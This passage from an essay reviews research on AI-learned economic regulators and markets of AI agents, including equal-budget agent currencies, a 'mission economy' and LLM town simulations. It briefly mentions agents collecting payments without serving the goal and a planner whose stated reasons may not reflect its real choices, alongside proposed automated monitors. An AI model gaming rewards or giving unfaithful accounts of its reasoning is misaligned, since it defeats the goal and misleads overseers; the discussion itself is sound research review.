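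*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) comes closer to a learned regulator for language models. An outer "researcher" tries to raise a welfare score by changing the prompts, feedback and tools of an inner model that writes strategies for players in social dilemmas. The researcher learned to provide different information depending on which welfare formula it had to maximize. But it mainly helps the inner model find cooperative strategies and doesn't use taxes or payments. It also controls the inner model's instructions, which a regulator of independent companies couldn't do.

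### Markets for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to trade with one another on a large scale, whether or not anyone plans it. They argue that people should design these markets in advance, partly because the agents will act too quickly for humans to supervise every transaction. They cite the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have caused. To limit such damage, they suggest partly separating the agents' markets from the rest of the economy, for example with a special currency.

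They propose giving every user's agent the same amount of this currency to spend on shared resources such as computing power. If two users want the same holiday accommodation, one agent could let the other user have it in exchange for a payment, then spend the money on something its own user cares about more. Ideally, the result would pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and remaining money to their own.

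Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair result. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals, and such agents could also bid more skilfully with the same budget. People without agents would not be represented in the market. The proposal would therefore need other protections.

A second proposal is a "mission economy", in which payments steer many agents towards a public goal such as protecting the environment. Agents might collect the payments without serving the goal, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose several levels of oversight. Automated monitors would look for fraud and other problems, a second automated system could freeze suspicious transactions, and people would decide the hardest cases.

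This proposal mostly leaves the design of the rules to people, but a learning regulator could help choose the payments. Unlike a regulator of human taxpayers, it could practise on copies of the actual agents. That would answer much of the Lucas critique, but only until the agents changed. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), a regulator chooses market rules for people who negotiate through language models. Releasing a new model can change which rules the regulator prefers before anyone uses the model, because the option of switching to it already affects the negotiations.

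### Objections and replies

Populations of language models may not behave like populations of people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a tourist district in Nepal with 100 agents that earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. When 20 agents received a cash payment, they still held 96.7% of it 311 time steps later. A regulator trained on this population would learn that giving people money hardly increases spending, and that lesson would be a poor guide to most real economies.

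Switching the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. This suggests the agents' behaviour depended much more on the underlying model than on what they had experienced. If so, giving such agents longer to adapt wouldn't make a regulator's scores more realistic.

Karten and colleagues partly address this objection by matching their workers' incomes to census data, but realistic incomes don't guarantee realistic responses to taxes. Koster and colleagues' approach is stronger because they trained on human choices and tested each rule on new people. For AI markets, Tomašev and colleagues recommend small pilots with a clear purpose, such as managing a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. Researchers could also test policies on several language models and prefer policies that work with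 all of them.

People may also object to rules they can't understand. Koster and colleagues gave their regulator no memory so that its payments would depend only on the current round and they could show the whole rule in a simple chart. Participants rated this rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, even though equal shares are much easier to explain. They had learned the rules by playing, so the ratings may reflect how predictable the payments felt rather than how well participants understood the rule. Karten and colleagues argue that a planner that reasons in words is easier to interpret, but its stated reasons may not be the real cause of its choices.

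The hardest objection is about who chooses the regulator's goal. Koster and colleagues let players vote so that researchers wouldn't have to choose a welfare formula. But the researchers still chose majority voting, which can harm minorities. In one of Karten and colleagues' experiments, three workers elected a planner every year. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the regulator's objective, much as laws protect them in a democracy, but someone would still have to decide which protections to add.

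Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could design a simulation to increase inequality and then present the result as neutral advice from an AI. They recommend publishing the code and describing the training data so that outsiders can check for this. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want people to use learned rules only as proposals, with elected representatives deciding whether to adopt them.
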